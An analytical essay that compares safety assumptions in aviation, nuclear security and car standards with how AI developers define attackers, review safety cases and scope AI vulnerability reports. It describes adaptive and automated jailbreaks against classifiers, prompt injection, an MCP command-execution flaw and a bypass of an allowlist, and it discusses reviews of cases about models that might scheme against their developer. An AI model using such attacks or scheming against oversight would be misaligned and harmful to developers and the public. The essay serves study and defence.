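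Even so, Boeing was never convicted. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that the department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the deal by failing to run a proper compliance programme, that the court rejected a proposed guilty plea in December 2024, and that the department agreed in May 2025 to drop the charge. In exchange, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion, but it could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). Judge Reed O'Connor said the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

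On 31 March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit declined to revive the criminal case against Boeing (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). It refused a rehearing in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can refile the charge if Boeing breaches the new agreement. Payments from a $444.5 million fund under that agreement were about to start in September (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). Divided equally, that is about $1.28 million for each person killed. The only individual to stand trial, Boeing's former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, was acquitted of fraud in 2022.

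The FAA, whose guidance had permitted the assumptions, had a duty to change its rules but paid no damages. The US Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case about Varig Airlines, that people generally can't sue the government over how the FAA certifies aircraft.

### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official review of the loss, said in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and there was no automatic extinguisher where it broke out. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, his 2009 review traced the danger to design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989.

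The Nimrod's safety case was completed about 18 months before the fire. It took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and was meant to find hazards like this one. According to passages quoted in the London Review of Books, the fault lay in a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Unlike Boeing's assumptions, which were at least written down, this one was an attitude among the people doing the work, and it made the safety case seem to them like paperwork to confirm what they already knew.

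Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but it is weaker than it looks. A rare combination of a leak and a hot pipe can go unnoticed for decades and still be too likely to accept. Two of the three design flaws were also introduced after the aircraft entered service, so its early record was that of a different design. In the review's judgement, earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

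Three organisations shared the work on the safety case, and Haddon-Cave's review criticised each for something different:

- **BAE Systems**, the contractor, wrote most of it. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the finding that BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed XV230 was among them. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete.
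- **The Ministry of Defence project team** was that customer. It gave the job to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and signed them off. It later classified the fire risk as tolerable.
- **QinetiQ** was the independent adviser. It never clarified what its role was, failed to read the reports, and endorsed the work anyway.

The review held BAE and the project team substantially responsible for the failure of the safety case. QinetiQ bore "a share of responsibility", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. None of the three was excused by the others' failures, even though BAE had concealed information and the customer had signed without reading the reports.

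Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review on how financial cuts and reorganisation also put pressure on the project team while it was preparing the safety case. The review found faults in safety cases generally, too. Some were written only to give the desired answer, and audits tended to check how people had produced the document rather than whether it was right. In the Nimrod case, a second or third signature added much the same kind of check.

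In 2010 the Ministry of Defence set up a Military Aviation Authority to regulate its aircraft. Under this system, named officers called duty holders are personally accountable for risks to life from the aircraft they operate, so they can't claim that checking was somebody else's job. They resemble the "risk owner" whom Feakins and colleagues want in AI companies.

### The attacker a nuclear plant must withstand

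Saboteurs, unlike pilots or equipment, deliberately look for weaknesses in a safety argument, so operators of nuclear power plants need to know how strong an attacker to prepare for. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides this for them by setting a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant's security must be able to defeat.

The public version of the design basis threat is in a federal regulation, 10 CFR 73.1. As amended in 2007, it describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die and who know which equipment to target. They may attack in several groups at several entrances, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. The threat also includes vehicle bombs on land or water, and cyberattacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps details such as the number of attackers secret. Its inspectors stage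 mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years, so the operator has to show that its defences work against them.

Under another regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, a plant does not need design features or other measures specifically to protect it from attack by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The rule dates from 1967, when an opponent of a planned reactor in Florida argued that the plant should be able to survive an attack from Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld the rule the next year, accepting that defence against foreign enemies was a job for the armed forces.

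Together the two rules cover every attacker, with the operator responsible for stopping those within the design basis threat and the state responsible for stronger ones. In practice the boundary is less clear, because a terrorist group could fit both descriptions. In 2007 the NRC decided not to add a deliberate airliner crash to the design basis threat, on the grounds that other federal agencies protect plants from air attacks. A court upheld that decision in 2009. But in the same year the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to assess what a large airliner would do to the building and show that the design would limit the damage, so an operator may still have to prepare for an attack it isn't responsible for stopping.

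The weakness is that the regulator may define the threat by what the industry can afford. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office examined how the NRC had revised its definition of the threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001. NRC staff had removed some weapons from their draft after the industry objected. The office concluded that this created the appearance that the changes were based on what companies thought they could reasonably defend against rather than on the threat itself. If the state then fails to cover the difference, plants remain exposed even though someone is responsible on paper. The rules may change, because President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to overhaul its regulations, including those on reactor security.

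### Parts built for an assumed car

The organisations in the cases so far knew which aircraft or plant they were dealing with. A company that makes a braking chip may not know which cars will use it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, has a procedure for suppliers to develop such a part for an assumed vehicle, and calls the part a "safety element out of context".

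Suppose the supplier assumes that the car will switch to backup brakes within a tenth of a second of a fault signal. It designs and tests the chip on that basis, and tells its customers about the assumption in writing. A carmaker that buys the chip must check whether its own car switches that fast. If the car takes half a second, the carmaker can change the car, ask the supplier to change the chip, or try to show that the difference does no harm. It cannot rely on the supplier's tests alone, because they assumed a faster switch.

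This divides the work sensibly, since the supplier knows what it assumed and the carmaker knows the car. But it works only for assumptions that the supplier has noticed and written down. Even a single company can fail to check whether its own assumptions still apply. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had based MCAS on the 737 MAX on data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without properly evaluating whether they were still valid.

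ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. A car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed, for example if low sun dazzles a camera or a driver trusts the automatic steering enough to fall asleep. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers these cases and requires developers to look for reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduce the resulting risk, and keep watching for new problems once the cars are on the road. A carmaker that expects drivers to stop paying attention might add a camera that checks where they are looking. Under this standard, the developer has to examine whether drivers will stay alert and can't simply make it a condition of using the car.

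The standard counts mistakes, laziness and overconfidence as misuse, but not deliberately altering the system or using it to cause harm. This exclusion matters a great deal for AI. A separate cybersecurity standard covers hackers. Both ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and product liability law determines whether a manufacturer must compensate someone injured through foreseeable misuse.

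### Who writes, who checks and who acts

| Field | Who writes the assumption | Who validates it | Who must act if it proves false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners (737 MAX) | The FAA in general guidance, and the manufacturer for each design | The manufacturer, with FAA review that it may partly carry out itself | The manufacturer fixes the design, and the FAA can order changes or ground the fleet |
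| Military aircraft (Nimrod) | The contractor, with unwritten beliefs shared by everyone involved | The Ministry of Defence project team, with an independent adviser | The Ministry of Defence, as owner and operator |
| US nuclear security | The NRC | The NRC, which also tests each plant's defences | The operator up to the design basis threat, the state beyond it, and the NRC if the threat itself needs revising |
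| Car components | The supplier | The carmaker | The carmaker and supplier, by changing the car or the part |

In three of the four fields, someone other than whoever made the assumption is supposed to check it. The exception is nuclear security, where the NRC both defines the attacker and decides whether that definition still holds. The two aircraft cases suggest that a separate checker is not enough if it lacks its own source of facts. The FAA depended on Boeing to tell it about MCAS, and the Nimrod project team depended on BAE to tell it which hazards were still open. A carmaker is in a stronger position because it can measure its own car.

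Nuclear security is also the only one of the four that specifies in advance who deals with events beyond the assumption. In the aircraft cases, lawyers and reviewers had to answer that question after people had died.

### Where general-purpose AI differs

The automotive procedure would be hard to apply to AI, even though it looks like the easiest to copy. An AI developer resembles the chip supplier, and a business that builds a product on its model resembles the carmaker. But a braking chip does one job in a car, whereas the same language model may answer customers' questions, write software and read medical records, so its developer can't write a short list of conditions that covers every use. A carmaker also has engineers who can test a component, while the shop in the earlier example may have nobody who could tell whether its chatbot resists impostors. The shop also wouldn't know what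 to check without the developer's safety case, which Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues say customers do not receive.

A design basis threat would be even harder to copy. Saboteurs have to bring weapons to a reactor, where guards can see them and soldiers can eventually stop them, whereas people can misuse a chatbot from home with the same tools as everyone else. The armed forces can intercept an aircraft on its way to a power plant, but there is no obvious equivalent for stopping a state-backed hacker who is using a chatbot. A government could take responsibility for stopping the strongest attackers, but it would often need AI developers' logs to find them.

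A universal jailbreak works on every copy of a model, including those in products whose deployers did everything right, whereas a hole in one nuclear plant's fence does not expose other plants. The jailbreak is more like the MCAS fault, which was present in every 737 MAX. Regulators could ground the MAX because they knew where every aircraft was. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards for everyone within hours and search its logs for signs that an assumption is failing, so it has less excuse than Boeing had for waiting until a second accident. A developer that has released its model for anyone to download can do neither, and nobody else can recall the copies.

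## Which attackers do AI developers plan for, and who checks that choice?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells power plants which attackers they must be able to defeat, but AI developers mostly decide this for themselves. They have to decide separately for attackers who misuse a model through its website or app and for those who try to steal its weights, the trained numbers that make it work. A thief who has the weights can run a private copy with no classifiers, logs or account bans.

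### Where Anthropic drew the line in 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes both choices. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing whether the model was that capable.

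Anthropic planned for misuse by individuals and groups with something like an undergraduate science degree. The biosecurity experts it consulted thought a model would mostly help such people through repeated conversations over a long period. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks and did not try to block single, easily found facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. At first, its new classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic kept the detailed threat models secret to avoid encouraging anyone to try them. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders can't check whether Anthropic chose the right threat models.

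For theft, the standard promises a high level of protection against "most attackers":

- **In scope:** hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
- **Out of scope:** state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and certain insiders.

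Anthropic excluded the state programmes and the ten or so groups because further testing "should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". Tests can support or refute this claim about the model's abilities, and Anthropic did determine before release that Opus 4 didn't need the next level of protection. But the reasoning covers only harm that the thieves would do themselves. A state's hackers could sell the weights or lose them to a second thief, and then the people with undergraduate degrees would have an unprotected copy.

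The exclusion of insiders caused a dispute. Until May 2025, the policy behind ASL-3 explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The next version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, a change that Anthropic (2026) describes in its history of the policy as a minor revision to a footnote. It took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, publicly accused the company of quietly weakening its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them.

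The footnote defines "sophisticated" by access, not by skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A basic insider is anyone else on the staff. The standard therefore covers basic insiders but leaves out sophisticated ones, who could steal the weights most easily. Anthropic did add a control that would hinder sophisticated insiders, requiring a physical security key, a stated reason and another person's approval for any access to the weights, but it doesn't claim that this is enough to stop them.

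### What the later frameworks cover

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July 2026 version separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer that paused alone might leave AI development to less careful ones.

| What the model can do | Attackers the whole industry should withstand | What Anthropic itself plans |
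|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals, fairly small teams and opportunistic thieves | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to make new ones | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Protections of at least ASL-3 strength for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on the worst threats |
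| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Teams backed by leading states, and malicious employees up to the chief executive | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, better red-teaming and outside review |

The table now includes the two groups that the 2025 standard left out, targeted state attackers and insiders with access. But they are in the middle column, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally. Even for the first row, where it expects to meet the industry standard, Anthropic says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

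Other developers describe attackers by skill and resources. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk concerns novices making known weapons, and the "Critical" threshold includes experts making highly dangerous new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to attackers with low to medium resources. Microsoft's thresholds cover everyone from low-skilled people to experts with doctorates.

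These thresholds describe who a model might help, but even safeguards meant to stop novices must withstand experts' jailbreaks, because novices can reuse them.

The thresholds also depend on what the developer compares its model with. OpenAI measures how much a model helps attackers beyond the tools available in 2021. If it compared against today's tools instead, each new model could look harmless because competing models already gave dangerous help.

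OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's threat models. Because the group is internal, its review is a check on the people who write the threat models but not on the company.

### Why the tester's attacker matters

Suppose a developer tries 1,000 published jailbreaks on its model and ten work. It might report that attacks succeed 1% of the time. But a real attacker can keep trying. If each new attempt had an independent 1% chance, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. Attackers who learn from their failures should do better.

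*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attackers who could study each defence and adapt to it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Human attackers did at least as well in a contest with more than 500 participants.

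The original researchers mostly tested against attacks designed before the defence existed. Their figures were accurate for an attacker who never changes approach, so the researchers needn't have been careless or dishonest. But a safety argument that used those figures for the public internet would rest on a false deployment assumption.

The 90% figure doesn't apply directly to a commercial chatbot, though. Researchers can usually keep trying without losing their accounts, and many of the 12 defences were single measures, while a large developer combines several. Results from 2026 are mixed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported that an improved version of the company's classifiers gave strong protection against universal jailbreaks over more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Soon afterwards, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reported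 that a fully automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. But the attack triggered the classifiers many times, so a developer that looks for suspicious patterns across requests would have a good chance of noticing it.

This, together with the Institute's earlier finding that universal jailbreaks had become much harder to find, suggests that safeguards can make an attack slow, expensive and easy to notice, but not impossible. A developer's claim should therefore specify how much time, money and knowledge the attacker has, because the claim "Our model resists jailbreaks" is either false or too vague to test.

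### How to write the attacker down

The UK AI Security Institute offers a method in *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). It has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the safeguards and how they should meet that requirement.
3. Collect evidence on whether they do.
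4. Plan how to reassess them after release.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The shop with the chatbot could follow the same steps. It might require that someone with a discarded parcel label, one free evening and no inside help be unable to get a customer's address. The shop would then give testers a label and an evening. If any of them got the address, the safeguard would have failed, and nobody could argue afterwards that this kind of attacker didn't count. The shop would also know that it had no evidence about an attacker with a friend on the staff.

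Anthropic's ASL-3 standard names the attackers and the outcome to prevent, and it requires monitoring after release. It also requires red-teaming to show that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to get consistent dangerous help. But according to a footnote, this requirement doesn't specify the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark. Anthropic published a fuller account of its safeguards separately. Still, a company that sets the pass mark after seeing the results can pass much more easily than one that sets it beforehand.

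A developer could also follow all five steps but plan for a weak attacker in the first one. The method makes that choice visible, but someone outside the company still has to judge it.

### What outside reviewers could see

Two reviews from 2026 tried to check this choice for an unusual kind of attacker, the AI model itself. The safety arguments under review concern models that might secretly work against their developer, so the "threat model" describes the goals such a model would have and what it could do.

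A team from Arcadia Impact, which runs a taskforce on AI governance, reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the six reviewers worked from public documents: the safety case, the company's safety framework and the model's published summary. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on their draft.

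The reviewers had no access to any hazard analysis behind DeepMind's safety case, or to a description of the system it covered. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the bare model or also the tools and memory that staff might connect to it. They also didn't know whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had only meant it as research. The case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

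The reviewers also found gaps in the list of threats. DeepMind's framework treats human misuse and misaligned models as separate categories, and the reviewers could not tell whether the case covered a person misusing a model that was itself scheming. Their own list of routes to severe harm included two that a developer could miss even after dealing with every attacker on its list: an existing model weakening the company's safety systems in a way that a later model exploits, and ordinary unreliability causing harm without any scheming.

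The other review concerned Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers the company's models up to 15 July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), from METR, thought Anthropic was probably right to conclude that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, rather than that the safeguards or alignment training worked well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

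That agreement is temporary, because Anthropic, like DeepMind, is working to remove the limits its argument depends on. Once those limits are gone, the argument will have to rely more on the safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues had more evidence than the Arcadia team because Anthropic gave them its internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, they relied entirely on that report and called their own review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

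METR had much better access for its next review, because Anthropic shared a private version of its Risk Report and extensive other data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

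Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to say that this had happened and to publish its overall conclusions about risk. Better access probably made METR's judgement more reliable, but the public has to take more of it on trust.

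*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR doesn't deserve that trust because it is too small, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

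The comparison with accountants seems fair on independence. It doesn't show that METR's conclusions are wrong, and a reviewer trying to please Anthropic would hardly have called the company's report far from adequate. METR's lack of authority looks like the bigger problem, because it can't demand documents as a bank supervisor can and sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it.

Anthropic said that its production safeguards would have prevented what its models did in three incidents. Rep. Casar's office replied in a letter that nobody outside the company could evaluate this assurance while Anthropic withheld the logs.

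Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company created to help oversee it, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic did ask one of its own models to review a draft, and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The 24-minute review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete redaction of an important incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The review also acknowledged that a model is a poor judge of whether models like it can be trusted.

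### The entrance that nobody listed

A threat model can include the right attackers but omit a way they could gain access. Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic because a setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic admitted that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in its weapons threat model.

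During the same period, Anthropic was describing its ASL-3 protections to the public. In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the danger as very low without considering the contractor platforms. It has since revised that rating to low.

Anthropic also used a model to search the affected conversations, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The false assumption therefore probably did no harm, but only by luck. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist without its knowledge.

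In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. The contractors did not take any weights, but they had some legitimate access and abused it, much like the insiders in the May 2025 dispute.

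### Is the line drawn where the developer can pass?

Developers have good reasons to limit which attackers they plan for, because no safeguard stops everyone. A stated limit gives testers a definite target and shows governments which attackers the company isn't prepared for. It also lets the company spend money where it will do the most good. Anthropic says it introduced more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3. It would make little sense to hold back a model until it was secure against the best state hackers if those hackers would gain almost nothing from stealing it.

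Critics object that the company being tested also sets the standard and can change it. The insider footnote is one example. Another is Anthropic's May 2026 change to its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said in its policy history that the change would track the danger better. But in August, as The Next Web points out, it reported that its models might give those attackers significant uplift and did not meet the new threshold.

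The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to keep changing or working around thresholds when a model crosses one but seems harmless. The blogger also expects developers to act if a model seems dangerous without technically crossing a threshold, and praises Anthropic for disclosing so many of its own failures. The post's main request is a much higher bar for loosening a rule when a model is about to break it.

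thezvi also objects to the list of threats itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a step in its misalignment argument, and considers eight routes by which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. thezvi argues that ruling out those eight provides little evidence about other routes, because the eight were ones Anthropic knew about and had prepared for. This is the same mistake as testing a defence only against attacks its designer has already seen. The contractor platforms did not involve misaligned models, but they are a good example of a risk missing from the list.

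Both changes of wording made it easier for Anthropic to say that it met its own standard, and one came only days before the company said so. Neither proves that Anthropic acted in bad faith. The new weapons threshold may well be better, and a company that could never relax a rule would be reluctant to write strict ones. A developer that wants people to believe such a change is about safety could apply the old and new wording to the same model, publish both results, and have an outside reviewer compare them before release.

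## Who decides whether a reported attack counts as a security flaw?

A developer chooses its threat model before release, but outsiders keep finding attacks afterwards. The developer usually decides whether each attack exposes a flaw or just shows how the product works. Many software companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells researchers how to report a weakness and what the company will do with the report. Some also run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. Both cover only certain products and certain kinds of weakness.

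Deciding whether a reported attack is in scope also determines who has to fix it. Suppose a researcher tells the developer of the shop's chatbot that anyone with a discarded parcel label can get a customer's address. If the developer accepts the report, it will probably add an identity check, which will protect every shop that uses the chatbot. If it replies that checking identities is the shop's job, each shop has to add its own check, and a shop that never hears about the report won't.

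### No reward, or no responsibility?

A company can refuse to pay for a report and still fix the problem. For example, Anthropic has published sample programs that show developers how to connect AI models to other software. One version of the rules for reporting flaws in them, Anthropic's *Security Policy*, offers no bounties but thanks researchers who report problems in good faith. Another version, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, makes the samples "not eligible for security vulnerability reporting". Both versions warn that the samples are for teaching and not ready for real use, but only the second leaves a developer who has copied a sample to find its flaws without its writers' help.

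A company can also say that preventing the attack is somebody else's job. That may be a fair division of work, but it is only the company's opinion. Liability law, not a bounty policy, determines who would have to compensate a victim.

### What 264 AI companies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined how AI companies decide which reported attacks count as security flaws. They searched company websites, bounty platforms and search engines for the disclosure policies of 264 companies drawn from the research firm Gartner's product lists. They found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

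From those 48 policies the researchers collected 140 mentions of particular AI flaws and counted how often each flaw was in scope. Some of the results were:

| Kind of flaw | Mentions | In scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model without permission) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
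| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but its results give 14%, which matches one in seven. Each percentage is a share of the mentions of that flaw, not of all the companies, so the figures are easy to misread. The ten mentions in which companies accept prompt injection can represent at most ten companies, or about 4% of the 264.

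The other 96% might still accept such a report. The company behind Cursor, an AI coding tool, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy but has fixed some, including one that involved prompt injection. When a policy doesn't mention AI flaws, a researcher who finds one can't predict how the company will respond.

Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three groups:

- **Proactive (46 companies, 17%).** These companies explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage reports. Another 29 add AI to their ordinary security rules, and eight, including OpenAI, send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.
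- **Silent (115 companies, 44%).** They accept security reports but have not updated their own policies to cover AI.
- **Restrictive (103 companies, 39%).** This group consists of the 96 companies with no reporting channel and seven that explicitly refuse reports about AI.

Calling all 46 companies in the first group proactive seems generous, because a separate channel could be a well-staffed safety team or an unmonitored inbox. The study could not show what happened to reports after they arrived.

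Companies that build products on other developers' models may be unable to fix a flaw in the model. About 48% of model providers mentioned AI flaws in their policies, compared with 17% of the other companies. Piao and colleagues recommend that application companies either pass reports on to the model provider or tell researchers which model they use and where to report its flaws. Otherwise, a researcher could report a jailbreak to the supplier of a shop's chatbot and never reach the only company able to fix it.

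### Good and bad reasons for excluding a flaw

Eight of the companies said they excluded certain reports because the impact on security was too small, and seven said they did so because the model was behaving as expected. Others said that they couldn't reproduce such problems reliably, that the risk was low, or that no direct fix existed.

Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing every one might be impossible. The first reason makes sense if a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, but much less if the chatbot helps the user make a weapon, because the victims are outside the session. The second reason is true as far as anyone knows, but it is a better argument against paying for every jailbreak than against taking responsibility for them, since safeguards can still slow attackers down. Anthropic expanded its bounty programme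 to universal jailbreaks because it believes safeguards will improve if people keep attacking them.

Whether a company accepts a report also depends on how the researcher describes the attack. Companies nearly always accept reports that strangers can read customers' data, but they often reject reports that a model said something it shouldn't. If a prompt injection makes a shop's chatbot reveal a customer's address, both descriptions are accurate, but the researcher would do better to report it as a data leak.

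The exclusions cover many of the harms that reach the public. Piao and colleagues linked 320 incidents from a public database to 47 of the companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation together made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accept reports of such problems. Some large companies give much more attention in their policies to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err), which accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

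Some of this mismatch comes from the database, which relies heavily on news reports, and a chatbot's racist answer makes a better story than a security hole that a company quietly closed. A company can also close a single hole, but correcting one false answer doesn't stop all the others. For this reason, Piao and colleagues ask companies to track such problems and let outside researchers study the data, without insisting that they pay for reports of bad content. Such tracking and access seem a sensible minimum for a harm a company knows its product causes.

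### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard for connecting AI models to tools such as databases and code editors. Anthropic created it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted it. In April 2026, OX Security, a company that sells security software, argued in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that MCP had a critical design flaw.

The argument is about STDIO, a type of connection in which an AI application starts a tool as a separate program on the same computer. The application's settings contain the command that starts the tool. Anthropic's official software kits run that command without checking what it does, so anyone who can change the settings can run any program on the machine.

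Whether this is dangerous depends on who can change the settings. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that MCP was originally for a single application, such as Claude's desktop app, talking to a program on the same computer. The owner of a laptop can already run any program on it, so the STDIO design gives the owner no new power. But other companies later built web services with MCP, and some let customers or even strangers supply the settings. The command then runs on the company's server. The design rests on the deployment assumption that only trusted people control the settings, which was false for those services.

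OX Security ran commands on six live services and made more than 30 disclosures to the makers of affected products, which led to at least ten entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, all rated high or critical. It also estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable, but that number is much less certain. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, it is an extrapolation from about 7,000 servers on the public internet that had STDIO active, and outsiders can't necessarily change the settings on all of them. Running commands on the six live services is better evidence that the problem is real.

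Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected". The flyingpenguin blog post *Ox Security Report*, whose author promotes their own security tool, quotes a longer reply from Anthropic that appears in OX's full report: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". According to OX, Anthropic considers downstream developers responsible for checking what users enter. Anthropic had not issued a public statement when VentureBeat published its article, so most of what is known about its position comes from OX, the company criticising it.

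VentureBeat sets out the technical case for Anthropic's position. STDIO exists to start programs, so a version that could not start arbitrary programs would not do its job. Blocking certain commands might only move the attack to the programs still allowed. And because the standard is meant for every kind of tool, it is hard to decide in advance which programs are legitimate.

OX Security replies that one change to the official kits would protect every product built on them, whereas Anthropic's approach requires thousands of developers to each implement the same check correctly. Carter Rees, an AI executive interviewed by VentureBeat, similarly argues that when so many independent products fail in the same way, the failure is no longer a developer's mistake.

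Both sides could cite Flowise, a tool for building AI agents. Its developers knew about the risk and allowed only certain commands, as Anthropic's position would require, but OX bypassed the restriction in one step. The bypass is good evidence against relying on downstream developers. It is also evidence against one of OX's proposals, to include a list of permitted commands in the official kits, because a similar list failed in Flowise.

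OX Security made a stronger proposal in a technical companion to its report. It suggested that a developer who wants the kit to run arbitrary commands should have to switch on a setting whose name marks it as unsafe. This wouldn't stop an attacker, but the developer would learn of the assumption when it mattered, and STDIO could still start programs. Anthropic's technical objections don't seem to rule this out. Anthropic did add a note to its security documentation advising caution with STDIO, nine days after OX first contacted it in January 2026.

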